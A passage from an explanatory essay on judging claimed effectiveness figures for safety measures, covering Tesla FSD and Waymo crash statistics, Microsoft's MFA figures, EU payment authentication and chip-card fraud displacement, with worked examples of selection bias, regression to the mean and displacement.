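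Tesla used to claim that Autopilot users were nine times less likely to crash (Nedelea, 2025, *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*). It compared Autopilot miles with an average for all roads, although it recommends Autopilot only for highways, where crashes are rarer. In November 2025 it dropped Autopilot from the FSD figures and began to separate highways from other roads, which was an improvement.

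A change in the mix of roads can also make a system look worse over time. Motorhead cites a decline in miles per collision as evidence that FSD has deteriorated. The share of FSD driving away from highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the crash rates Tesla published for 2025, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before on every road. That is not enough to dismiss Motorhead's argument, but a fair test would compare the same type of road in both periods.

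### Tesla's answer

Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid" one, and says the US average only reinforces the conclusion. This reply is good as far as it goes, because both groups are Teslas, with the same crash sensors and the same definition of a major collision. But the claimed benefit is much smaller on this comparison, a factor of 2.4 in the February figures instead of eight.

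Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of tables prepared for European regulators, allows a closer test. It covers January to October 2025 in North America and divides roads into four types.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
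| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Across all roads combined, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as those using FSD. But FSD did a larger share of its driving on highways. We can correct for that by multiplying the manual major collision rate on each type of road by the number of miles FSD drove there. This gives about 752 major collisions for manual driving on FSD's mix of roads, compared with 382 with FSD on, so the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

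Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. It describes the results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect, but the advertised multiples appear without that caution. Suppose crashes are three times as common per mile in bad conditions, and that these conditions make up 40% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles because drivers use FSD less in them. A system that made driving no safer would then appear 1.5 times safer than manual driving.

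The cars differ too. The FSD group includes only Teslas with Hardware 4, the company's newer computer. The manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, about as many as Tesla says its whole US fleet drives in that time, so it must include many older cars. If the FSD cars were 1.3 times safer because they are newer, that and the bad-weather effect would together account for a factor of 1.95, almost the whole gain. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers than those who don't.

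The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a factor of about two, and Koopman thinks a proper comparison might even show FSD to be more dangerous. He concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report supported no useful conclusions. But Tesla's own European tables, which came later, rule out a factor of eight or nine for the effect of switching FSD on.

Even a perfect comparison would measure a person supervising FSD against a person driving alone. It wouldn't show how the software would perform unsupervised, because drivers prevented some crashes by taking over.

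Tesla could test whether FSD reduces crashes much more easily than most deployers could test their own measures. It could offer a free trial to a random selection of owners who don't have FSD, then compare their airbag crashes with those of the owners who got no offer, counting all miles whether or not the system was on. At about 0.5 crashes per million miles, each group would need roughly 700 million miles to detect a 20% difference. That is about 280,000 cars per group for three months, and Tesla's US fleet has over three million.

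In Europe, where Tesla is seeking wider approval, the collision counts are much smaller. Benzinga's *Tesla Touts Full Self-Driving as 4.1X Less Likely to Crash* (2026) reports a figure based on 12 collisions with FSD on and 627 in manually driven Teslas, adjusted for distance. Because 12 is such a small count, the expected number of FSD collisions could be anywhere from about 6 to 21, which would put the factor between 2.3 and 8. In July, Tesla's European figure, based on fewer kilometres, was 5.2.

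### What regulators have said

The US regulator, NHTSA, hasn't endorsed or disputed Tesla's figures. When Reuters asked, it didn't address the findings and referred questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

On 16 June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the underlying data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked for written answers by 6 July. The letter is advocacy by two longstanding critics of Tesla, not independent evidence. Its complaints about airbags, car age and the five-second window come from Reuters, and the one about lost data draws on Koopman. The senators also suggest that Tesla may have picked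 the misleading comparison on purpose, but nothing they cite establishes this.

The letter's most useful point is that NHTSA couldn't check the claims with the data it collects. Carmakers must report crashes but not the miles their cars have driven, so the agency can't calculate crashes per mile. According to the letter, NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects and never designed them for comparing safety records.

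Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla gave officials in Sweden and the Netherlands figures that researchers consider misleading. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a months-long audit of the collision data in Tesla's European tables and ran more than 3,000 hours of its own tests before it provisionally approved FSD in April 2026. Such an audit can confirm that Tesla counted the crashes correctly, but drivers still chose when to use FSD, so its use wasn't random.

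### Waymo's matched comparison

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver in 11 US metropolitan areas. It compares them with human-driven cars in the same areas and adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood where its taxis drive. It also compares the same outcomes for both, such as crashes in which an airbag deploys. Outside researchers work with Waymo on the studies, which appear in peer-reviewed journals.

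Waymo claims 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries over 127 million miles, and Koopman quotes a 79% reduction in airbag crashes, or a factor of 4.8. That is smaller than Tesla's factor of eight, but it is much stronger evidence because it is measured against a matched baseline rather than the US average Tesla uses. One of the mismatches in Tesla's comparison also can't arise with Waymo, because no driver is there to take over the difficult miles.

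There are still good objections to Waymo's figures:

- Matching the place doesn't match the cars. Waymo's taxis are newer than most of the traffic around them, so unless the comparison adjusts for age as well, some of the gain belongs to modern braking systems.
- Waymo chooses where its taxis operate and in what weather. Adjusting for roads and neighbourhoods corrects part of this, but perhaps not all.
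- The company supplies the mileage. Federal rules don't require it, so outsiders can check the crashes but not the miles.
- The distances are short for measuring deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.
- Crash rates leave out other harms. The senators' letter cites a report that Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, which wouldn't count as a crash.

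The objection about car age matters most for anyone deciding whether to buy a new car or take a taxi. For a city that wants to know whether replacing its current traffic with Waymo's taxis would reduce injuries, the right baseline is that traffic, including its old cars. Whether a baseline is sound depends on what the reader is trying to decide, so they should settle that first.

### Before and after

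Many organisations have no comparison group, so they compare results with their own past. They report, for example, that fraud fell by half after a new filter, or that break-ins dropped after a security upgrade. This keeps the organisation and its customers roughly the same, but organisations tend to adopt measures just after a bad period. An unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one even without a new measure, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

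If a retailer has 1,000 shops that each face the same risk and average four burglaries a year, about 51 of them will have eight or more in a given year purely by luck. Those 51 will average 8.7. If the retailer fits alarms in them and the alarms have no effect, they will average four burglaries again the next year, and their total will fall from about 440 to about 200. The retailer could truthfully report that burglaries fell by 54% in the shops with alarms.

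Shops differ in their risk of burglary, so part of a bad year usually reflects a bad location, and the drop the following year is smaller than if the bad year had been all luck. If the average shop has four burglaries a year and luck accounts for half of the variation between shops, one that had ten can expect seven the next year, a 30% fall without any new security measure.

A short "before" period can make a comparison unreliable even when nobody chose it for having bad results. Tesla reports that its rate of major collisions with FSD on local access roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025. It compared the same ten months of each year, which removes the effect of the seasons. But the 2024 rate is based on 14 collisions, and the uncertainty range for the change runs from a 68% fall to a 4% rise.

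The retailer can avoid the problem by choosing half of the 51 shops at random and fitting alarms only there. Burglaries will fall in both halves, and the difference between them is the effect of the alarms. If the retailer has already fitted alarms everywhere, it can compare the new burglary rate with an average over several earlier years, leaving out the bad year that prompted the decision.

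## Who uses the measure and who does not

The third check on an effectiveness figure is to ask how people came to have the measure and how else they differ from those without it. The retailer with the burglar alarms could pick half of its shops by lot, but few deployers work that way. Instead, customers, staff or managers decide who gets the protection, and the people who get it usually differ from those who don't. A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because the two groups differed from the start. Tesla's drivers create one whenever they switch FSD on for the easier miles.

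Microsoft's 99.9% claim concerns multifactor login (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Somebody has to turn MFA on, and few people had when Microsoft began publicising the figure. Microsoft has attached the number to three different statements, so a reader has to work out what the 99.9% is a share of before asking who had turned MFA on.

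### Three statements with one number

Microsoft wrote in its blog post *One simple action you can take to prevent 99.9 percent of attacks* that MFA can block over 99.9% of account compromise attacks, which is a share of attacks. Alex Weinert, Microsoft's director of identity security, gave a share of compromised accounts at a security conference in 2020, when he said that a compromised account had a 99.9% chance of not having had MFA, according to The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA*. Microsoft has also said that accounts with MFA are more than 99.9% less likely to be compromised, in a line quoted by the security news site OODA Loop. Only this last figure, a relative risk reduction, shows account owners how much safer MFA makes them.

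The share of attacks a measure blocks is the weakest evidence of its effectiveness. Microsoft counted more than 300 million fraudulent sign-in attempts a day on its cloud services, or about 9 billion a month. The Register reported that attackers got into 1.2 million Microsoft business accounts a month. So about 99.99% of attempts failed, although about nine in ten of those accounts had no MFA. The two counts don't cover quite the same services, but even if only a tenth of the attempts were aimed at business accounts, 99.87% of those failed. Most attempts are automated guesses at passwords, and most guesses are wrong, so an ordinary password blocks roughly 99.9% of attacks in this sense.

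In another post, Microsoft used a fourth wording, putting the compromise rate for accounts with any kind of MFA at "less than 0.1 percent of the general population". This could mean less than a thousandth of the usual rate, or that attackers get into fewer than 0.1% of accounts with MFA. OODA Loop's summary uses the second meaning. If that were a monthly rate, MFA would reduce the risk by only about 80%, since attackers were getting into 0.5% of all business accounts a month.

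### From the share of victims to the risk reduction

Converting Weinert's statement about victims into a risk reduction requires one more number, the share of all accounts that have MFA. Suppose 11% of a million accounts have MFA, and one of the 1,000 break-ins in a month hits an account with MFA. That is one break-in per 110,000 accounts with MFA, compared with 999 among the 890,000 accounts without it, or one per 891. The first rate is 0.81% of the second, so the relative risk reduction is 99.2%.

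In general, if *v* is the share of victims who had the measure and *a* is the share of everyone who has it:

relative risk reduction = 1 − [*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] × [(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*]

The table keeps Weinert's figure fixed, so that *v* is always 0.1%, and changes only the adoption rate.

| Accounts with MFA | Victims without MFA | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 90% |
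| 11% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the top row, MFA has no effect. If one account in a thousand uses it, one victim in a thousand will too, and the organisation can truthfully report that 99.9% of victims lacked it. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how well a vaccine works from the share of patients who have had it. When most people have had a vaccine, it can look ineffective because many patients have had it too. Similarly, if 95% of accounts had MFA and it cut the risk by 90%, about two-thirds of the victims would be MFA users.

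The 11% in the table is Microsoft's figure for MFA adoption, which Weinert and a colleague gave in the same talk. They were discussing business accounts, and the 99.9% may cover a different population. Adoption among consumers was similar or lower, and slides in Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Anatomy of Account Takeover* (2018) put it below 10% for Google accounts. At 5% adoption, the risk reduction would be 98.1%.

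Rounding also matters. A figure that rounds to 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95%, which at 11% adoption means a reduction of between 98.8% and 99.6%. Reductions that look similar as percentages can leave very different numbers of break-ins. For every 1,000 break-ins that accounts would suffer without MFA, a 99.9% reduction leaves one and a 99.2% reduction leaves eight.

### Counting break-ins that nobody reported

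Microsoft returned to the question in 2023 with a proper study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, by Meyer, Burt and colleagues. They had difficulty identifying compromised accounts because victims often just change their password and tell nobody, or tell their employer, who doesn't tell Microsoft. The company has billions of accounts and can't inspect them all.

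They borrowed the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate, for example, how many people inject drugs. You start with a complete count of one part of the hidden group, such as those in treatment, which is called the benchmark. You then estimate what fraction of the whole group that part represents, and divide the count by that fraction. If 500 people who inject drugs are in treatment, and a survey finds that a quarter of all such people are, the multiplier is 4 and the total is about 2,000.

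Specialists produced Microsoft's benchmark by examining the logs of business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022 and deciding whether somebody had broken into each one. Meyer and colleagues then used random samples of accounts with and without MFA to estimate what fraction of break-ins the benchmark had captured. The multipliers and the numbers of accounts below follow from their published figures.

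| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins the specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all break-ins this represents | 2.6% | 0.21% |
| Multiplier | 39 | 466 |
| Estimated break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Accounts | 752 million | 704 million |
| Estimated break-in rate | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk reduction is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. The abstract instead leads with the fact that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but 98.99% of accounts without MFA did too.

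The study can also be used to check Weinert's figure. In 2022, 99.17% of the compromised accounts lacked MFA, down from Weinert's 99.9%. MFA adoption had risen to about 52% by then, and at that rate 99.17% converts to a 99.2% risk reduction. Weinert's 99.9%, at 11% adoption, also converts to 99.2%. The share of victims without MFA fell because more people had it, not because it had become less effective. Both shares come from Microsoft, and the 99.9% is rounded, but the agreement is encouraging.

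The multipliers are harder to accept. The specialists confirmed ten times as many break-ins without MFA as with it. The gap grows to 119 times only because the multiplier for accounts without MFA is twelve times as large, based on an estimate that a break-in was twelve times as likely to reach the specialists if the account had MFA. With the same multiplier for both groups, the risk reduction would be 90.6% instead of about 99%.

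That could be true. A login challenge leaves a record, and organisations that require MFA may watch their accounts more closely. But the opposite is also possible, since an attacker who has passed the second step looks like the genuine user and may set off no alarm. Measuring the fraction directly requires a way to recognise break-ins that the specialists never looked at, and Meyer and colleagues don't explain how they did this. They also define the fraction loosely, as the proportion of sampled accounts that were both in the benchmark and compromised. Dividing by that would give the number of accounts, not the number of break-ins. They presumably mean the proportion of compromised accounts that were in the benchmark.

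### Who had MFA

In business systems, an administrator at the customer organisation, such as a university's IT department, decides which accounts need multi-factor authentication (MFA) and what kind they get, so these accounts were not assigned MFA at random. An administrator who requires MFA has probably taken other sensible precautions too. According to The Register, Microsoft found that switching off legacy authentication (old login methods that ask only for a name and password) cut the likelihood of compromise by 67% by itself, and that the risk rose to 7% for accounts that had one of the old email protocols enabled. If careful organisations make both changes, a comparison of accounts with and without MFA overstates the benefit of MFA, because it includes some of the benefit of switching off legacy authentication.

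If the accounts without MFA were five times as likely to be broken into for reasons unrelated to MFA, the true reduction would be 96% instead of 99.22%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 92%. For MFA to have no effect, they would have to be about 127 times as likely, which is not credible. Selection could also make MFA look less effective than it is, if an organisation gives it first to administrators and executives, whose accounts attackers want most.

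Selection and the multiplier together could shrink the reduction further. With equal multipliers and a fivefold difference in underlying risk, it would be only about 53%. But a second sample in the study makes this combination hard to believe.

### Stolen passwords and text messages

Meyer and colleagues also examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked between April and September 2022, looking at the 30 days before each leak was discovered. Attackers had definitely tried the stolen password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks, and attackers got into about 113 accounts.

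The paper's conclusion describes this as a 98.56% reduction in risk, but there was no unprotected group to compare with, so the number is a block rate, like the first of Microsoft's three statements. It is far more useful than that one, though, because every attacker in the sample had the right password, and without MFA nearly all of them would have got in. Even if Microsoft's other defences would have stopped 30% of them, the risk reduction would still be 97.9%. Careful passwords can't explain the result either, since these passwords had already leaked. On this evidence, MFA in 2022 stopped well over 90% of attempts to take over ordinary business accounts, and the uncertainty is mostly about how close the true figure is to 100%.

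The paper also compares types of MFA in the same sample. Attackers got past codes sent by text message in 1.66% of cases, and past Microsoft's phone app, Authenticator, in 0.99% (codes) or 0.97% (notifications). Text messages therefore stopped 98.3% of attacks, and the app about 99%. The paper describes text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, which a reader might take to mean that they stop only about 59% of attacks.

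The 40.8% is the difference between the two failure rates divided by the failure rate for text messages, so it is accurate to say that the app had 40.8% fewer failures. The same results also mean that text messages failed 69% more often than the app, or that they stopped a share of attacks 0.7 percentage points lower. In every 1,000 attacks by someone with the right password, about 17 would succeed against text messages and 10 against the app. That difference is worth having for a large company, but text messages still protect the people who use them from most of these attacks.

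The comparison also rests on few break-ins. The overall failure rate of 1.44% implies that about two-thirds of the 7,861 accounts used text messages, which leaves about 25 break-ins among the app users. With so few, the true failure rate for text messages could be from 8% higher than the app's to more than twice as high. Administrators also chose the type of MFA, so the two groups already differed.

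### The mix of attackers

A block rate also depends on the kind of attacker. Researchers at Google and New York University sorted more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts, mostly from early 2018, into automated bots, phishing and attacks on specific people (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*). Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, even from users who have never turned on MFA. The researchers recorded how often attackers failed each kind of check.

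| Check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Owner's phone number (typed in) | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | too few cases |

Asking for the last login location stops bots completely and phishers hardly at all, because phishing pages ask the victim for it. The overall percentage of attacks that any of these checks stops mostly depends on what share of the attacks came from bots. If 98% of attacks on accounts with text-message codes came from bots, 1.9% from phishers and 0.1% from targeted attackers, the codes would stop 99.9% of attacks. If the shares were 80%, 15% and 5%, the same codes would stop 98.2%, and 18 times as many attacks would succeed. A deployer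 that attracts more bots can therefore report a higher block rate without improving its checks.

The success rates against phishing are somewhat generous. Doerfler and colleagues calculated each as the share of checks shown that were not passed. A phisher who skipped the text-message code and tried a different check, as happened with 38% of those codes, counted as stopped. When the researchers counted by account instead, and included accounts where Google had shown no check, they found that Google had kept phishers out of 92% of them. They also warn that some bots only test whether a password works and never try to get further.

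Selection affects the comparison between rows too. Google shows the strongest check the account allows, so it asks for a login location only if the owner has registered no phone. The phishers in the bottom row were therefore attacking different people from the phishers in the top row.

Phishing has since changed in a way these tables don't reflect. Microsoft's 2019 post already named real-time phishing as one of the two main ways past a second login step. In this attack, the criminal passes the victim's code to the genuine site before it expires. Criminals now sell ready-made kits for it. As more attackers use this method, the overall block rate for codes and prompts falls towards their block rate for phishing, which probably falls too. Security keys, small devices that check they are connected to the genuine website, should remain much more effective. Google's sample contained no successful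 attacks against them, but it was so small that the margin of error was 28 percentage points.

It is hard to say how far the figures had fallen by 2026, because Google's data are from 2018 and Microsoft's from 2022. The old numbers are still in use. Microsoft wrote in *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication phase 2 starting in October 2025* that MFA can block more than 99.2% of account compromise attacks, but the original 99.22% was a reduction in risk across all accounts in mid-2022, not a share of attacks blocked.

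### When nobody chooses

Google has since switched on its version of MFA, two-step verification, for over 150 million people who hadn't asked for it, which makes a useful contrast with studies of people who chose MFA. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among the people enrolled this way, far less than 99%.

Part of the gap between 50% and 99% is probably selection, since people who sign up for extra security tend to be careful in other ways. Probably more of it arises because Google's users already had suspicious-login checks, which stopped nearly all the bots. The 50% is therefore what a permanent second step adds to those checks. Anyone deciding whether to make MFA compulsory on a service that already has good defences should expect an effect closer to 50% than to 99%.

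The 50% figure is also hard to interpret. Google's wording suggests that it compared enrolled users with their own past, but 9to5Google (2022) reported a comparison with people who weren't enrolled. Google also decided whom to enrol, and if it began with people who had a working phone number on file, they may have been easier to protect than the rest.

Results from volunteers can also make a measure look like less of a nuisance than it is for everyone else. In the Google study, people who had turned on MFA passed 82% of text-message checks. When Google showed the same check to a random sample of ordinary users on their own familiar devices, only 45% passed. Part of the gap arose because Google let people in the experiment skip the check after five seconds, but a company that estimated the nuisance of compulsory MFA from its volunteers would still underestimate it.

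### Payments that skip the check

In the European Union, the law determines which payments can skip MFA. Since 2020, payment firms have had to apply strong customer authentication, which is MFA for payments, unless a payment is exempt. The exemptions include small contactless payments, transfers between a customer's own accounts, payments to people the customer has marked as trusted, and online payments that the bank's software rates as low-risk. A bank that skips the check is liable for unauthorised payments, so it has a reason to skip it only for safe ones.

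This can distort a comparison of checked and unchecked payments in either direction. Suppose that, without any check, criminals make 100 of every million risky payments and 5 of every million safe ones. A bank checks all the risky payments, stops 80% of the fraud among them, and exempts the safe ones. The checked payments now have 20 frauds per million and the exempt ones 5, so a very good check appears to make fraud four times as common. Another bank has a check that does nothing, and it can't use the check on risky payments, such as purchases from foreign websites. It has 5 frauds per million among checked payments and 100 among the rest, so it can advertise a 95% reduction.

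Both patterns appear in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. It covers the EU, Iceland and Norway, which is all of the European Economic Area except Liechtenstein.

For credit transfers, where customers send money from their bank accounts, the fraud rate was higher with the check than without it. The EBA and ECB explain convincingly that this doesn't mean the check is less effective. About 70% of the online transfers exempt from the check went between a customer's own accounts, to trusted payees, or through secure corporate systems. The fraud rate in the corporate systems was around 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all transfers. However, payments to trusted payees had a higher fraud rate than the average transfer.

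The check also can't stop someone who has been persuaded to pay. Payments that criminals tricked victims into making accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. The victim passes the check, and the fraud goes into the statistics as an authenticated payment. A fairer test of the check would count only payments that the criminal made, but a reader who wants to know whether customers are safer needs figures for both kinds of fraud.

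In the EEA in 2024, the fraud rate on card payments made without the authentication check was twice the rate on payments made with it. This comparison makes the check look more effective than it is, because the two groups contain very different purchases. The fraud rate by value was 0.091% for remote card payments, mostly online, and 0.007% for payments in person. Of all card spending, about 72% was in person and about 64% was authenticated. The two shares must overlap, so more than half of the authenticated spending was in person, where fraud is rare anyway.

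The payments made without the check are also a mixture. Most of the in-person ones are contactless, with a fraud rate that rounds to zero, which makes the check look worse than it is. The online ones include payments that the shop initiates, such as subscriptions, and a large "other" category that firms reported as outside the rules. These two categories had fraud rates of between 0.12% and 0.18% in 2024, which makes the check look better than it is. These distortions partly cancel out, but the remaining factor of two may not be close to the effect of the check.

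The choice of average also matters. The EBA and ECB report that most types of exempt online card payment had fraud rates above the 0.033% average for all card payments, which includes in-person purchases. The payments that banks had exempted as low-risk had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09%, close to the 0.091% average for remote payments. Either the banks' software is not very good at picking safe payments, or authentication brings the fraud rate on riskier payments down to about the same level. A fraud rate for authenticated online payments alone would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison of payments with and without authentication combines shops and websites.

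The EBA (2025) also highlighted in its press release that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require the check, than for domestic payments. But buying from another country is riskier for other reasons too. Fraud rates were higher outside the EEA even when the customer passed the check, so part of the difference must reflect the kind of shop, the kind of purchase or weaker cooperation between banks.

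The EBA concluded that the 2020 requirement had helped to reduce fraud. That seems likely to me for cards, but the report's data begin in 2022, so they don't cover the time before the rule.

The check may also cause some of the fraud on exempt payments, if thieves who can't pass it look for payments that skip it, much as chip cards pushed thieves towards online shopping fraud. That would raise the fraud rate in the unchecked group and again make the check look more effective than it is.

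Banks could measure the effect of authentication directly by requiring it on a random 1% of the payments they normally exempt, rather than letting through a random 1% of the payments they block. Because the payments would be chosen at random, the difference in fraud between them and the other exempt payments would measure the effect of authentication on that kind of payment. The samples would have to be large because fraud is rare. If 0.08% of payments are fraudulent, a bank would need roughly 60,000 payments in each group to detect a halving of fraud. European card holders make over 100 billion payments a year, so a large bank could collect that many quickly. Some customers would have to confirm a purchase they could otherwise have made with one click, but nobody would lose any protection.

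## Whether attackers went elsewhere

An attacker who meets a protective measure may give up or switch to another target, channel or method. Criminologists call this switch displacement. Organisations seldom see it because they usually measure harm only where they installed the measure. The fourth check on an effectiveness figure is therefore to find out how harm changed in the places attackers would have tried next.

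The retailer with the burglar alarms has this problem even if it chooses at random which shops get them. Suppose it fits alarms in half of its shops, each half had 100 burglaries a year before, and the alarms cut this to 20 in the protected half. The result depends on whether the burglars move to the other half.

| What the burglars do | Burglaries in shops with alarms | Burglaries in shops without | Reduction, comparing the two halves | Fall in all burglaries |
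|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those put off by an alarm give up | 20 | 100 | 80% | 40% |
| Half of those put off go to the other shops | 20 | 140 | 86% | 20% |
| All of those put off go to the other shops | 20 | 180 | 89% | 0% |
| Burglars become wary of the other shops too | 20 | 60 | 67% | 60% |

The comparison gives its highest figure when the alarms prevented nothing overall and its lowest when they prevented the most. The bottom row shows what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, a fall in harm beyond the protected place.

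Whether displacement matters depends on who is reading. In every row of the table, a shopkeeper considering an alarm can expect 80% fewer burglaries, but a police chief who wants fewer burglaries across the city needs the figures in the last column.

### Visa's chip card figures

American banks and shops began moving from magnetic stripes to chips in the mid-2010s, later than most rich countries. The stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for every payment, so a copy is of little use. From 1 October 2015, the card networks made shops without chip terminals, instead of banks, pay for losses from copied chip cards.

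Visa (2019) published three results together, each comparing the first quarter of 2019 with the third quarter of 2015, just before the rule changed.

| Visa's figure | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Down 87% | Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade | Dollars |
| Down 62% | Counterfeit fraud at all US merchants | Dollars |
| Down 40% | All fraud with the card present, including lost and stolen cards | Rate |

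The 87% fall is the easiest figure to misread, because thieves could take counterfeit cards to merchants that hadn't upgraded. The 62% fall includes those merchants, so it is the better measure of what happened to counterfeiting. The gap between the two figures doesn't prove that fraud moved, though. Assuming Visa followed the same merchants over time, whether fraud rose elsewhere depends on how much of the 2015 fraud was at the merchants that later upgraded, a share Visa didn't publish. If it was 71%, fraud at the other merchants stayed level. If it was 85%, fraud there rose by about 80%, and if it was 60%, fraud there fell by about a quarter.

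The gap between the 62% and 40% falls is more informative. Federal Reserve data for 2015 put counterfeiting at about 83% of in-person card fraud. If Visa's mix was similar, a 62% fall in counterfeiting would by itself have cut all in-person fraud by about 51%. Visa reported only 40%, so other kinds of in-person fraud must have grown, by about two-thirds if in-person spending was level and by more if it rose. Most American chip cards don't need a PIN for purchases, so a thief can still use a stolen card.

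None of Visa's three figures covers online, postal or telephone purchases, where the chip gives no protection. Visa defines these "card-not-present" transactions in the small print but gives no figure for them.

### Fraud by other routes

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collected figures for both kinds of purchase from the card networks. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) published them in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*. Fraud rates are usually given in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or $1 of fraud for every $10,000 spent.

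| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| In-person fraud rate (basis points) | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote fraud rate (basis points) | 15.45 | 18.71 |
| Overall card fraud rate (basis points) | 13.55 | 13.46 |

A bank that reported only in-person fraud could have announced a 21% fall in a single year, during which chip payments grew from 3% to 26% of in-person spending. But remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, more than in-person fraud fell, and the overall fraud rate barely moved. About $370 million of that rise would have happened even at the 2015 fraud rate, because people shopped online more.

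The fall in counterfeiting also didn't last for every kind of card. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, studied debit cards for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. On networks that send separate messages to authorise and settle a payment, such as Visa and Mastercard, the counterfeit fraud rate fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021, when chips handled most in-person debit spending. Criminals were still copying the magnetic stripe, which cards carry as a backup. Over the same six years, the rate for lost or stolen cards on these networks nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5.

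This looks like a contradiction of Visa's 62%, but it needn't be one:

- Visa's comparison ended in early 2019, and the debit rate rose at some point between 2017 and 2021.
- Visa included credit cards, which accounted for well over half of counterfeit fraud in 2015 and 2016. Hayashi covered only debit cards, from larger banks, and included Visa's competitors.
- Visa's baseline was a single quarter and Hayashi's was a full year.
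- Hayashi had to estimate how much of the larger banks' debit spending was in person, because the Federal Reserve doesn't publish that split.

The two would conflict only if Visa's 62% applied to debit cards alone and lasted until 2021, and Visa claimed neither. Still, the 62% is weak evidence of the lasting effect of chips. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, puts the counterfeit rate on these networks at 8.0 basis points in 2023, only 11% below 2015. In Australia and France the rate was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

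Losses can also move from one victim to another without any fall in fraud. As the 2015 rule shifted the cost of counterfeits to shops, banks' loss rate on in-person debit fraud fell between 2015 and 2017 and again between 2019 and 2021. But the total rate on the same networks rose from 10.1 to 14.9 basis points between 2017 and 2021. In 2021 shops lost 7.9 basis points, banks 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. A bank that published only its own losses could have reported progress while fraud was rising.

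### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003, crime researchers Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient, a single number for displacement. It uses crime counts from three areas, before and after a measure is introduced. Area A is the target of the measure, area B is the buffer where displaced crime would most likely go, and area C is the control, which shows the general trend.

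quotient = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (A after ÷ C after − A before ÷ C before)

The quotient's denominator is the direct effect, which is negative when crime in the target area falls relative to the control. The numerator is the change in the buffer. The quotient is positive if both fall, and negative if crime falls in the target but rises in the buffer. Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* reproduces the original guide to interpreting the result.

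| Quotient | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits greater than the direct effect |
| Near 1 | Diffusion about equal to the direct effect |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion, but less than the direct effect |
| 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement, but less than the direct effect |
| Near −1 | Displacement about equal to the direct effect, so no net benefit |
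| Below −1 | Displacement greater than the direct effect, so worse than doing nothing |

In the burglar alarm table, if crime elsewhere was steady, the quotients from top to bottom are 0, −0.5, −1 and 0.5.

For chip cards, in-person fraud can serve as the target, remote fraud as the buffer, and total card spending as the control. That spending was $5.22 trillion in 2015 and $5.56 trillion in 2016.

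- **Buffer:** remote fraud rose from 6.51 to 8.22 basis points of all card spending, a change of +1.71.
- **Target:** in-person fraud fell from 7.05 to 5.23 basis points of all card spending, a change of −1.82.
- **Quotient:** 1.71 ÷ −1.82 is about −0.94.

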